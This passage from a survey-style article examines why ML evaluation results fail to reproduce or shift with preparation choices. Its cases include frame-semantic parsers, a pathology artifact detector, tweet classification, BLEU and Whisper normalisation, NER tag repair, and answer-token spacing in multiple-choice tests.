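OPEN-SESAME's F1 varies by up to 1 point on FrameNet 1.5, and by up to half a point on 1.7, when only its random starting values change. SEMAFOR's 0.6-point lead with the older tools could therefore be due to chance, though its leads of 1.9 and 1.5 points with the newer tools are probably real. OPEN-SESAME's lead of more than 7 points with predicted frames is far too large to be due to chance. It is arguably the most relevant result, because new text doesn't come with the correct frames. Kabbach and colleagues suspect that the best version of SEMAFOR does poorly with predicted frames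 because much of its training data is dictionary-style example sentences, which differ from running text. The standard version, trained without those sentences, scored 61.8 in both settings.

On the common pipeline with the older tools, SEMAFOR scored 2.7 points lower than in the published comparison, and OPEN-SESAME scored 4.8 points lower. It is hard to say why, because the test items and the lists of frames and roles had changed at the same time, as had the grammar tools for OPEN-SESAME.

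Another of their experiments changed only the dependency parser. Replacing the 2006 parser with a newer one raised the F1 of standard SEMAFOR from 57.7 to 61.7 on FrameNet 1.5, but raised OPEN-SESAME's only from 60.7 to 61.3. SEMAFOR's 4-point gain was more than twice OPEN-SESAME's lead in the published comparison. On FrameNet 1.7, the same change added 2.3 points to SEMAFOR's score and nothing to OPEN-SESAME's.

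The team that added the example sentences to SEMAFOR's training data first removed those without any labelled roles. In the full system, this filter alone raised the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, a gain that a reader would naturally have credited to the extra sentences.

Results for choosing the frame held up better. A neural network still beat an older method on both releases of FrameNet, though by about 2 points instead of 3.

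Language models have since overtaken both systems. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (Devasier, Mediratta and Li, 2025) reports an F1 of 79.4 on FrameNet 1.7 for a fine-tuned model that doesn't need a dependency parser, 3.9 points above the best earlier system. But papers still disagree on the size of the test set. This one has 1,247 sentences, as many as the one in *Butterfly Effects*, but 6,714 frames rather than 6,446. The difference probably matters little for the 3.9-point lead. The extra frames are 4% of the total, so even if the model scored 25 points higher on them than on the rest, they would raise its overall score by only about one point.

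### Artifacts on pathology slides

Digital images of tissue slides often contain artifacts such as blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks. DiffusionQC, a detector published in 2026, learns what clean tissue looks like. It adds noise to an image, runs a step to remove the noise, and flags the areas where this works badly. No code was available, so Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt the detector from its description for *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*.

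They accepted a claim only if it survived four checks:

- **Test slides:** they redrew the 24 test slides at random 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, to see how much the score depended on which slides were included.
- **Retraining:** they trained the model again with a different random seed.
- **Division of the data:** they compared the existing split into training and test slides with 200 random ones.
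- **Missing steps:** they measured the effect of pre-processing that the original description leaves out.

The most important step missing from the description was the restriction to tissue. Much of a slide is bare glass, where an unrestricted detector raises too many false alarms. Moutselos and Maglogiannis therefore had to devise their own restriction. Their program kept a pixel if its colour was strong enough or it was dark enough, and set both thresholds automatically for each slide.

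This rule excluded 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles. The scorer doesn't count excluded areas as missed. The detector's sensitivity to blur, which is the share of the area marked as out of focus that it finds, was 0.892 when measured on the remaining area. The same predictions had a sensitivity of 0.527 on the whole marked area. Two teams could both follow the published description and report sensitivities that differ by 0.36.

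Adjusting the thresholds would not solve the problem. Blur makes tissue look paler and brighter, so badly blurred tissue fails both tests and looks much like glass. Thresholds loose enough to keep this tissue would tend to let in glass as well. A rule based on texture should do even worse, since blur removes fine detail.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis argue that only a program trained to recognise blurred tissue could tell the two apart. They did not test such a program or build a second simple rule for comparison, but their measurements fit the explanation. The rule retained more than 88% of the blurred areas on two slides where those areas had kept their colour. The overall figure of 41.4% comes mainly from a few badly blurred slides, and one slide contains 4.93 million of the 8.01 million out-of-focus pixels, so the percentage would probably be quite different on another set of slides.

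One of the paper's main claims did reproduce. DiffusionQC adds a training objective that pushes its internal representations of clean and damaged tissue apart. In the rebuilt version, this objective raised F1 from 0.673 to 0.688, and the gain was slightly larger with the second seed. Retraining alone changed F1 by only 0.0035. However, the objective improved the detection of pen marks, while the original paper introduced it to help with folds and air bubbles.

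DiffusionQC's published lead over a rival detector, GrandQC, did not reproduce. The published F1 scores were 0.784 for DiffusionQC and 0.762 for GrandQC, but the rebuilt DiffusionQC scored 0.688 against GrandQC's 0.755. Neither ranking is reliable. Four of the 24 test slides contain 70% of the annotated area that counts toward the score, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 0.07 lead for the rebuilt detector to a 0.21 lead for GrandQC. The result also depends on how the scorer treats GrandQC's marks for dark spots and foreign objects, a category that the test annotations don't include. If the scorer ignores those marks, GrandQC's F1 falls to 0.691 and the two detectors are practically tied.

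Sensitivity to pen marks was also much lower, at 0.526 against a published 0.866. The restriction to tissue excluded at most 4.1% of the marked pen area, so it can't be the reason. A difference in training data may explain it. The original team extracted 63,000 clean image patches, while the rebuilt pipeline extracted only 2,185 from the same number of slides, because the original paper omits the settings that determine the count. Moutselos and Maglogiannis couldn't test this explanation and don't claim it as the cause.

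A month later, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) tested another effect of the restriction in a controlled experiment, *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*. They retrained the detector on clean patches selected with a different tissue-finding method, and the share of clean tissue it wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 1.6%. The colour-based method had excluded fatty tissue and lung tissue, which contain large clear spaces, so the detector had seen too little of either to treat them as normal. The improvement remained when they cut the new training set to the size of the old one. However, these figures come from only four clean slides, and on a separate collection false alarms fell by only about 20%, which could be due to chance.

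### Tweets about moral reputation

A result can also be unreliable even when it reproduces exactly. In 2019, Jason Anastasopoulos and Andrew Whitford published a guide to machine learning for public administration researchers. As a worked example, they trained a model on 140 tweets from US federal agencies to identify those that concerned the agency's moral reputation. They tested it on another 60 tweets and reported a precision of 86.7%.

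de Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, obtained the same figure from the published data and code. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 different random splits of the 200 tweets. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with a median of 69%, and only six splits matched or beat the published result.

The pre-processing seemed an obvious possible cause of the failure to reproduce the result. The pipeline removed very common words and any word that occurred in fewer than 2% of the tweets. In such a small collection, these rules removed nearly every word, shrinking the vocabulary from 1,473 words to 70. This left 15% of the tweets with no words and another 24% with just one. A tweet about a partnership to interest girls in space and science became "learn". Anastasopoulos and Whitford had also applied the model to 26,402 unlabelled tweets. A quarter of these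 had no words left, and the model classified all of the empty tweets as being about moral reputation.

de Vos and Verberne tried six other pipelines, each on 1,000 splits. They kept the common words, the rare words, the capitals or the word endings, and in two cases kept rare words together with one of the others. Median precision stayed between 59% and 71%, and every version remained unstable. Keeping the common words reduced the share of empty tweets to 2%, but this didn't help much either. With so few examples, a model can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern. The word "memorabilia", for instance, occurs once in the collection, in a tweet that happens to be about moral reputation.

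The choice of pipeline moved the median by up to 12 points, while the standard deviation between random splits was 14 points with the original pipeline. Anyone who compared these pipelines on a single split could easily have mistaken random variation for an effect of pre-processing. De Vos and Verberne conclude that the task needs at least a few thousand labelled tweets.

### Selected cases and mixed causes

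Failed reproductions often reveal pre-processing choices that nobody thought to report, but they are a poor guide to how often such choices matter, because researchers have more reason to investigate and write up a large discrepancy than a close match. Some reproductions succeed despite incomplete descriptions. *The C-index illusion* (2026) rebuilt three published survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death, and had to fill in several unstated pre-processing choices. All three came close enough to the published results for the study to use them, although it set its standard for "close enough" only after seeing the results.

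A rebuilt system also usually differs from the original in several ways. The name recogniser may have differed in its tokens, its outside sources and its rounding, and the pathology detector certainly differed in its training patches. Testing one suspected step at a time shows that the step can matter, but showing that it caused the discrepancy requires restoring the original step and recovering the original score. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a case where this worked. Users of a published detector of AI-generated images could not match the paper's results, and after several rounds of discussion they learned that the original team had prepared the dataset differently. Once they added the missing operations, their results agreed with the paper.

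## The same outputs scored under different text rules

Failed reproductions are hard to interpret because they can have several causes at once. Rescoring saved outputs changes only the rule for comparing them with the references, so the whole difference in score comes from that rule.

### One translation system, several BLEU scores

Post used three text-processing methods to score translations by a single system, online-B, from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation. The German–English translations scored 31.2 BLEU when they and the references were tokenised with the Moses toolkit, 31.7 when compound words were also split, and 33.0 when the conference's official scoring program did all the processing.

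Across 12 language pairs, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about 1 point and ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. A reader can't correct for this by adding a constant, because the official program gave a higher score than Moses for nine of the pairs and a lower score for the other three. For English–Russian, the official program gave 32.0 and Moses gave 33.3.

Ignoring capitals usually raises the score too. With Moses tokens, it added 1.3 points for German–English and nothing for English–Russian. The average effect of case in these data is about 0.7 points, somewhat less than that of tokenisation, although Post calls case the largest effect. The two effects can add up, and the German–English score ranges from 31.2 to 34.2 depending on both choices.

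These gaps would matter less if papers stated their scoring rule. Post looked for it in seven well-cited translation papers and couldn't determine it for four. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its team had evidently tokenised the references themselves, but Post couldn't tell whether they had kept capital letters. Another group had split compound words but mentioned this only on the project's website.

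Post scored only one system, so we can't tell from these measurements whether two systems would swap ranks if the same rule applied to both. Speech recognition provides better evidence on this question.

### What Whisper's normaliser does

OpenAI tests Whisper on datasets whose transcript style the model has not learned, so a correct transcript can easily differ from the reference in form. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers wrote the normaliser. They read Whisper's outputs, looked for harmless differences that had raised its word error rate (WER), and added rules to remove them. The normaliser lowered WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because the references had a quirk, such as a space inside every contraction. OpenAI warned that these rules might suit Whisper's style better than that of other recognisers.

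Only the English version has rules for contractions, spelling and numbers. Every other language gets a basic version that deletes text in brackets, lowercases the rest, and replaces punctuation, symbols and a class of characters called marks with spaces. It does not change number words or variant spellings.

Using either version of the normaliser instead of none can even change which model looks better. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) compares two Whisper models, Large and Turbo, on speech recorded in cockpits. On raw text, Large has the lower WER, 68.49% against 70.20%. With the basic normaliser, Turbo has the lower WER, 49.49% against 52.23%, and its lead is slightly larger with the English one. Converting only the numbers gives Large the lower WER again.

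Punctuation is a common cause of such shifts because some recognisers output it and others don't. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a comparison of recognisers on noisy speech, keeping punctuation in the scoring lowered the word accuracy of QuartzNet and wav2vec2 by about 10 points. Neither model outputs punctuation, so the scoring counts an error at nearly every comma and full stop in the reference.

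### Digits and number words

Kacprzak and Fraś studied numbers in isolation. Most of their recordings were European Parliament speeches from the VoxPopuli collection, with between 1,528 and 1,968 recordings each in English, French, German, Polish and Spanish. VoxPopuli has two transcripts of each recording, one that mostly uses digits and one that spells numbers out. Kacprzak and Fraś added the small set of Polish parliamentary speeches and typed the digit version of its transcripts themselves.

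They ran four recognisers. Whisper large-v3 and OWSM v4 mostly write numbers as digits, Canary 1B writes them only as words, and its successor Canary 1B-v2 mostly uses words. As a fifth system, they ran Whisper with a prompt full of spelled-out numbers ("Today is May twenty-third…"), which leads it to write numbers as words. They scored each system's output against both transcripts, applying number normalisation to neither the output nor the transcript, to one of them, or to both. They also ran every text through the basic normaliser, so capitals and punctuation did not affect the scores.

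The table gives WER on the English recordings, with the spelled-out transcript as the reference.

| Number normalisation | Plain Whisper | Prompted Whisper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On neither text | 8.46 | 8.38 |
| On the output only | 8.77 | 9.03 |
| On the reference only | 8.24 | 8.99 |
| On both texts | 7.87 | 8.36 |

Prompted Whisper leads plain Whisper by 0.08 points when the numbers are not normalised and trails by 0.49 points when both texts use digits. Kacprzak and Fraś think the prompt made recognition slightly worse overall but also made the numbers match the reference. The 0.08-point lead could easily be chance, but the reversal is clearer on the Polish VoxPopuli recordings. There, prompted Whisper's error rate is 7.52% against 7.85% for the plain version before normalisation, and 7.23% against 6.97% after it.

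The measured gap between models also depends on how numbers are written in the reference. On the same Polish recordings, without number normalisation, plain Whisper beats Canary 1B-v2 by 0.10 points when the reference has spelled-out numbers and by 1.04 points when it has digits.

Prompted Whisper still led plain Whisper on the Polish parliamentary speeches after number normalisation, 12.52% to 13.32%. Part of the remaining gap is a difference in format, because plain Whisper sometimes wrote Roman numerals, as in "XXVIII posiedzenie Sejmu" (28th sitting of the Sejm), which the normaliser evidently did not convert.

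Kacprzak and Fraś also scored the correct transcripts against each other. On the parliamentary speeches, the version with numbers as digits and the version with numbers as words differed by about 2.2% WER, so a recogniser that made no mistakes could still score 2.2%. Normalising both versions brought the difference to zero. The English transcripts differed by about 1%, and by 0.3% after normalisation. Most of the remaining differences were in spacing, such as "well being" and "wellbeing".

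These are large amounts by the standards of the field. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2026 the three best systems for short English recordings on the leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, had average WERs of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. The leaderboard converts English number words to digits in both texts, which removes most of this problem from its English scores. But Kacprzak and Fraś say its multilingual scores also rely on Whisper's normalisation, which doesn't convert numbers outside English.

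### Scripts that lose their vowels

A more serious fault affects Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and related scripts, which write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, classes these signs as marks, and the basic normaliser replaces marks with spaces, which breaks words apart. The Finnish "ä" survives because the normaliser first joins the letter and its dots into one character, which Unicode classes as a letter, but the Indic vowel signs stay separate. In an example from *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024), normalisation turns the two-word Malayalam sentence for "This is an example" into five fragments.

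This lowers WER in two ways. The program deletes vowel signs from both texts, so a mistake that involves only a vowel sign disappears. The reference also has more "words" than before, so each remaining mistake counts for less. In the Malayalam sentence, one wrong consonant makes one word in two wrong before normalisation and one fragment in five wrong afterwards.

Manohar and colleagues measured the normaliser's effect using FLEURS, a multilingual set of recorded sentences. They tested the small version of Whisper and versions that others had fine-tuned for each language. The table shows how many points of WER the normaliser removed.

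| Language | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

The Malayalam figure is so high because the original model inserted many extra words, which gave it a WER of 287.4% before normalisation. The figures for the fine-tuned models are more informative, since nobody would use a recogniser with that error rate. Some of each drop is legitimate because the normaliser removes punctuation, as it does in English.

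A comparison between Whisper's normaliser and one designed for Indic scripts comes closer to isolating the fault. Collabora's *Breaking language barriers fine tuning Whisper for Hindi* reports a WER of 10.11% for a fine-tuned model with Whisper's normaliser and 17.35% with the Indic one. Two smaller models also looked 7 to 8 points better with Whisper's normaliser, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same. In this case the fault would have misled readers about how well the models transcribe Hindi, but not about which model to choose.

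The fault has been publicly known for years. In *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, thennal10 blamed bad normalisation and quoted OpenAI's admission that it lacked the linguistic knowledge to write rules for every language. Manohar and colleagues found that Meta and AssemblyAI had nevertheless used OpenAI's routine to evaluate their own speech recognisers, and that Hugging Face had built it into its widely used software library.

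The original program does not seem to have changed since. In September 2026, Kacprzak and Fraś still described the basic normaliser as replacing marks with spaces. A separate package, *whisper normalizer*, warns users about the problem and adds rules for Indic languages. *AfriSwitch* uses normalisers that linguists wrote for each of the 12 languages it tested, and these keep the accents and tone marks. Without these marks, the Yoruba string "igba" could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", and a recogniser would get credit for a word it had not identified. But the rules were not released, so nobody else can score a new system in quite the same way.

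The Open ASR Leaderboard has avoided the fault more than it has fixed it. In March 2026, its multilingual track covered only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, none of which uses an Indic script.

### Spelling and script

A normaliser can also do too little. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so two careful annotators may write the same word differently. *What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) scored Whisper models on Sudanese Arabic, first on raw text and then with rules that merge variant letters and attach the word for "and" to the word after it. These rules lowered WER by 4.9 to 7.1 points for models without any Sudanese training, and by 10.8 to 12.7 points for three models trained on Sudanese television speech. Whisper's basic normaliser lowered it by at most about one point.

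The difference arises because the television transcripts write "and" as a separate word, while the test transcripts mostly attach it. When models had learned the television spelling, it was therefore counted as an error on the test. On raw text, one of these models was 5.2 points behind an untrained Whisper model, and with Hamed's rules it was 0.4 points ahead. Neither gap is statistically significant, so this isn't firm evidence that the ranking reversed, but a team that looked only at raw WER would probably have dropped the trained model.

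Hamed's rule of attaching "and" raised the trained models' WER by about 1 to 1.5 points on test recordings from the television collection. The output and reference there already separated "and" in the same way, so merging the words shortened the reference without removing any errors.

Kurdish is a more extreme case because its writers use both Arabic and Latin script. Asadpour (2026), in *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set*, tested a speech recogniser from Meta on Garrusi, a Kurdish variety of Iran. The recogniser outputs Arabic script, but the reference transcripts are in Latin script, so no words can match and even a perfect transcript would have had a word error rate of 100%. The actual output scored 111.70% because it also contained extra words.

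Asadpour kept the reference fixed at 9,763 words and changed only the output, so changes in reference length could not have affected the results. Character error rate is calculated the same way as WER, but with characters instead of words.

| Form of the output | Matching words | WER | Character error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | 0 | 111.70% | 100.92% |
| Converted to Latin letters | 949 | 102.36% | 57.89% |
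| Converted, with accents and special letters simplified | 1,419 | 97.85% | 51.20% |

Most of the error remains after both conversions, so the recogniser clearly does badly on Garrusi. Asadpour declines to say what share of the original error was due to the script. The conversion program left hundreds of characters unconverted, and the simplified alphabet treats some different words as the same. The 111.70% figure does not measure recognition, but a program would report it without warning.

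The simplifying step is also easy to get wrong. An early version of Asadpour's table left out the letter "ü", so the program replaced each "ü" with a space. This split 170 reference words in two and raised the word count to 9,933.

In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) compared scoring programs on a much larger scale, with 691,648 transcripts in 52 languages. The average WER was 43.4% with a conventional normaliser from the scoring library JiWER, 39.6% with Whisper's, and 35.7% with their own program, which also accepts compounds with different spacing. Allowing for compounds made almost no difference in some languages and lowered WER by up to 20 points in others. Kuhn and Zimmermann treat the lower scores as an improvement, which seems reasonable for compounds. But a rule can also lower WER by destroying the text, as with the Indic scripts, so a low score alone doesn't show that a normaliser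 is good.

### From tags to names

A similar choice arises in scoring programs that find names in text. Most name recognisers tag each token. B-ORG marks the first token of an organisation's name, I-ORG marks any later token in it, and O marks a token outside any name. The scorer must turn these tags back into names to compute F1, but models sometimes produce invalid sequences, such as an I-ORG directly after an O.

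*Addressing Barriers to Reproducible Named Entity Recognition Evaluation* (Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos, 2021) gives an example from the phrase "Trade and Industry Secretary Ian Lang". A model tagged "Trade" as O and both "and" and "Industry" as I-ORG, so no B-ORG tag marks the start of the organisation. Some scorers count "and Industry" as an organisation, while others discard it. Lignos and Kamyab had earlier found this kind of difference between two scoring programs.

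To measure the effect, Palen-Michel and colleagues trained two multilingual language models, XLM-R and mBERT, to find names in African languages, with ten random seeds each. Discarding the malformed names gave a higher F1 in all 19 combinations of model and language, by 0.61 points on average. This is probably because malformed names are usually wrong, as in the example, so discarding them removes errors from the score. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

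They then imagined that one team had trained XLM-R and another mBERT, without knowing that their scoring rules differed. For Kinyarwanda, XLM-R leads by 2.37 points if its team discards malformed names and the mBERT team keeps them. If the teams swap rules, mBERT leads by 0.12 points. In seven of nine languages, swapping the rules changed whether the difference between the models was statistically significant.

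A shared rule would have solved the problem here. XLM-R leads on Kinyarwanda by 1.15 points if both teams keep malformed names and by 1.10 if both discard them, so the choice of rule hardly matters. In speech recognition, a shared rule is not always enough. Kacprzak and Fraś's two versions of Whisper were scored under the same rules, but which one ranked higher depended on whether those rules converted numbers.

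Discarding malformed names can also remove correct answers from the reference, because the reference can contain malformed names too. Palen-Michel and colleagues found three in a standard Spanish dataset and ten in the original version of a German one.

### Differences that users care about

Every normaliser ignores some differences that may matter to some users. Koluguri, Meister and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-ASR*, point out that a database may need "22" while a broadcast script needs "twenty-two", and that a pronunciation coach wants every "um" that a meeting summary should leave out. If the scorer removes these differences before comparing texts, developers get no credit for producing the form a user needs.

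One option is to keep the original text alongside the normalised version and score formatting separately, as Kuhn and Zimmermann's program does. On 1,000 English recordings, Amazon's and Google's speech recognisers both had a word error rate of 11.1%, but Amazon's made fewer errors in punctuation (11.5% against 15.5%) and capitalisation (5.4% against 7.9%).

The reference can also contain several correct answers. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) proposes a format in which an annotator can write {10|ten} {mm|millimeters}, and the scorer accepts any combination. Where the speech is unclear, the annotator can use a wildcard that accepts anything. This format covers many cases that a general rule can't, such as a word ending that even a careful listener can't make out.

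Sedukhin and Kostin used the format to check whether fine-tuning really helps. They fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on Russian voice messages and relabelled 500 of the test recordings from scratch. After 800 training steps, WER had improved by about 3% against the original transcripts, whichever normaliser they used, but had not improved at all against the new ones. They conclude that the model had mostly learned the dataset's spelling habits, including its way of writing a common swear word. This is plausible and fits Hamed's findings on Sudanese Arabic. However, the wildcards may explain some of the difference, because they hide any real progress on unclear speech.

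Extra references take work to write, and they make new scores incomparable with old ones. In Post's translation example, a second reference raised the online-B system's English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25 BLEU. Annotators also have to judge which variants are acceptable, instead of relying on the normaliser's rules.

Koluguri and colleagues instead built a test of 3,210 recordings, each with a formatting instruction such as "normalize numbers and symbols to spoken form". Their normaliser skips any step that would erase the requested format and applies the rest. The table shows WER on the recordings with an instruction about capitals and punctuation. The recognisers did not receive the instruction in this run, so both columns score the same outputs.

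| Recogniser | Standard normaliser | Capitals and punctuation kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.32 | 10.01 |
| Canary-Qwen | 3.59 | 10.08 |
| Parakeet | 3.75 | 9.40 |
| Phi-4 | 3.93 | 5.88 |

Phi-4 moves from last place to first. It gets slightly more words wrong than the others, but its usual style is much closer to the requested one. Its first place doesn't show that it follows instructions well, because its WER rose to 27.23% when Koluguri and colleagues actually gave it the instruction. Even with the standard normaliser, its WER rose to 19.76%, so most of the new errors were in the words themselves.

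The objection is a good argument against relying on a single normalised score, but it doesn't justify going back to raw text. Raw WER counts formatting differences as errors, so it favours recognisers whose formatting matches the annotators'. A team that needs digits or capitals can measure them directly and still use normalised text to count wrong words.

Rescoring can't measure how pre-processing affects what a model learns. The models Hamed trained wrote "and" as a separate word because their training transcripts did. Scoring them under another rule removes the penalty for this, but doesn't show whether they would have recognised more words if Hamed had normalised the transcripts before training. Rescoring also can't measure the effect of changing a model's input.

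## The same language model given differently prepared test questions

An experimenter can isolate the effect of preparation by running one trained model twice on the same questions, prepared in two different ways. If the model always picks its most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, nearly all of the difference in score comes from the preparation.

### The space before the answer letter

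Many multiple-choice tests end every prompt with "Answer:". The test program then takes the option letter that the model rates most probable as the next token as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Whoever writes the program has to decide whether the space between the colon and the letter belongs to the prompt or to the answer. The program compares bare letters if the prompt includes the space, and letters with a space attached if the prompt ends at the colon. These are different tokens. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found that published papers follow both conventions, and that Hugging Face's test program Lighteval is inconsistent from one dataset to another.

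Either convention seems reasonable. The bare letter is the same token that labels the option in the question, so the model can match it exactly. The letter with a space before it is the token that the tokeniser produces from ordinary text such as "Answer: D", so it is closer to the training data.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. All 15 models scored higher with the space attached, by 0.1 to 2.5 points (1.0 on average). The table shows the accuracy of seven of them.

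| Model | Bare letter | Space attached | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 1.70 |

The gains were statistically significant under McNemar's test for 13 models, but not for Gemma 3 12B or Mistral 7B. The test is used to check whether the questions that a model gets right in only one version favour that version by more than chance would explain.

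The choice also changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.38 points higher than Qwen 2.5 72B with bare letters and 0.64 points lower with the space attached. The two versions of Gemma 3 4B also swapped places, while the other models kept theirs. Neither lead at the top is very secure, because each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points and McNemar's test compared each model only with itself. But the choice shifted the gap between the top two models by 1.02 points, more than either lead.

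Across five other tests, the largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The text of *Mind the Gap* reports this gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, but the full results list it under TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy rises from 63.3% to 75.0%. The same model gained only 0.2 points on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, where it already scored 95.6%.

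When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 62.21% with both versions. Llama's tokeniser always separates a space from the digit after it, so the last token was the same either way. This is good evidence that the token causes the difference in accuracy seen with letters. Shuffling the options changed accuracy by about one point at most, and attaching the space to the letter added between 1.5 and 2.5 points in every order. Listing the options before the question had a much larger effect than the space, lowering accuracy by 17 points with bare letters.

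The effect nearly disappeared when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy was 69.64% with the bare letter and 70.11% with the space attached, not a significant difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the right letter is easier to pick out once the reasoning has reached an answer. They tested this on only one model, but the explanation seems likely to hold for others.

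The choice also affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Attaching the space reduced the average gap between the two from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B. The gap also shrank for most other models, but grew slightly for a few, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

How much this matters today depends on how a test obtains a model's answers. EleutherAI's *Multiple choice normalization* describes comparing the probabilities of the options as the standard method for every multiple-choice task in the organisation's test program, the LM Evaluation Harness. Evaluators use this method mainly for open-weight models, because companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't reveal all the probabilities it needs. The release notes in *lm-eval 0.4.12* list new features for the harness as late as 2025. Stanford's test program,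 HELM, has switched to having models write the letter of their answer, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

Newer tests often give the model an instruction and read its written reply. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes this for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Evaluators usually write their own version of the test, so the instruction can differ even though the questions are the same. The space before the answer letter probably matters little for current leading models, which mostly reason before they answer, but it can still distort comparisons of small models and of models without instruction training.

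### Strings that happen to be one token

The probability of a longer answer also depends on how the tokeniser splits it. Ideally, a model would give "hello" the same probability whether the word is one token or two. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how far real models are from this ideal, without training a second model for comparison.

Their method relies on the fact that byte-pair encoding stops adding tokens once the vocabulary reaches a size fixed in advance, such as 32,000. The strings just before the cutoff became tokens and the strings just after it did not, although the two groups are otherwise very similar. A sudden drop in probability at the cutoff must then come from tokenisation. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare people just above and just below the threshold for a benefit. The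 equation is

average log-probability of a string = f(rank) + ψ × W

Here f is a smooth trend over the order in which the algorithm would add the strings, W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, and ψ is the effect of being a token. Lesci and colleagues fitted the equation to a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had not been tokens. This difference of 2.88 nats means that being a token made strings near the cutoff about 17 times as probable on average, though the effect on individual strings could vary. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

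The effect fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of training, but then slowly grew again. One would expect it to shrink steadily, because an untrained model that gives every token the same probability would show a large effect and a perfect model would show none. In the untrained model, a string split into two tokens has a probability of 1/V² instead of the 1/V it would have as one token, where V is the vocabulary size. The effect was also about as large with 850 million parameters as with 340 million, so making models bigger may not remove it. All the models were small by current standards and learned only from English text, so the factor of 17 is a poor guide to the models people use now.

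A test that compares the probabilities of whole answers could favour an option that is a single token. Lesci and colleagues don't measure test scores, but they suggest the effect may help explain why language models tend towards short outputs.

### Questions in unfamiliar tokens

Models can cope with text split into tokens in ways they never saw in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-trained models questions from 20 tests, changing only how the text was split. One version used a random split into smaller tokens than usual, and the other made every character its own token. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and, in brackets, the average share of its normal score that each model kept across all 20 tests.

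| Model | Normal tokens | Random split | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 68.0 (93.4%) | 64.4 (90.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 56.6 (87.7%) | 44.2 (79.4%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5 | 43.2 (73.1%) | 30.4 (62.0%) |

Zheng and colleagues are right to call the effect of a random split small for Qwen, but not for the other two models. Percentages of the normal score also understate the losses, because a model that guesses gets 25% on MMLU. With single characters, OLMo 2 scores 30.4%, barely better than guessing, but this counts as keeping half of its normal score.

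Preparing the questions differently can also change which model scores higher. On the harder part of ARC, OLMo 2 leads Llama 3.1 by 77.0% to 76.2% with normal tokens, but Llama 3.1 leads by 62.1% to 39.6% when the text is split into tokens at random.

The tolerance seems to come largely from instruction training. When Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters, models without this training wrote garbled text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". The researchers believe that all the models read the odd tokens as misspellings. A model trained only to continue text carries on in the same style, while one trained to answer instructions replies normally.

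Later work examined models' internal workings. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B's internal state at the end of a prompt under normal and unusual splits throughout training. The two states grew more alike in nearly every layer, but on average they moved apart in the final layer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' tolerance of unusual splits to their ability to reassemble whole words from single characters. Its evidence comes from three models and four sets of questions.

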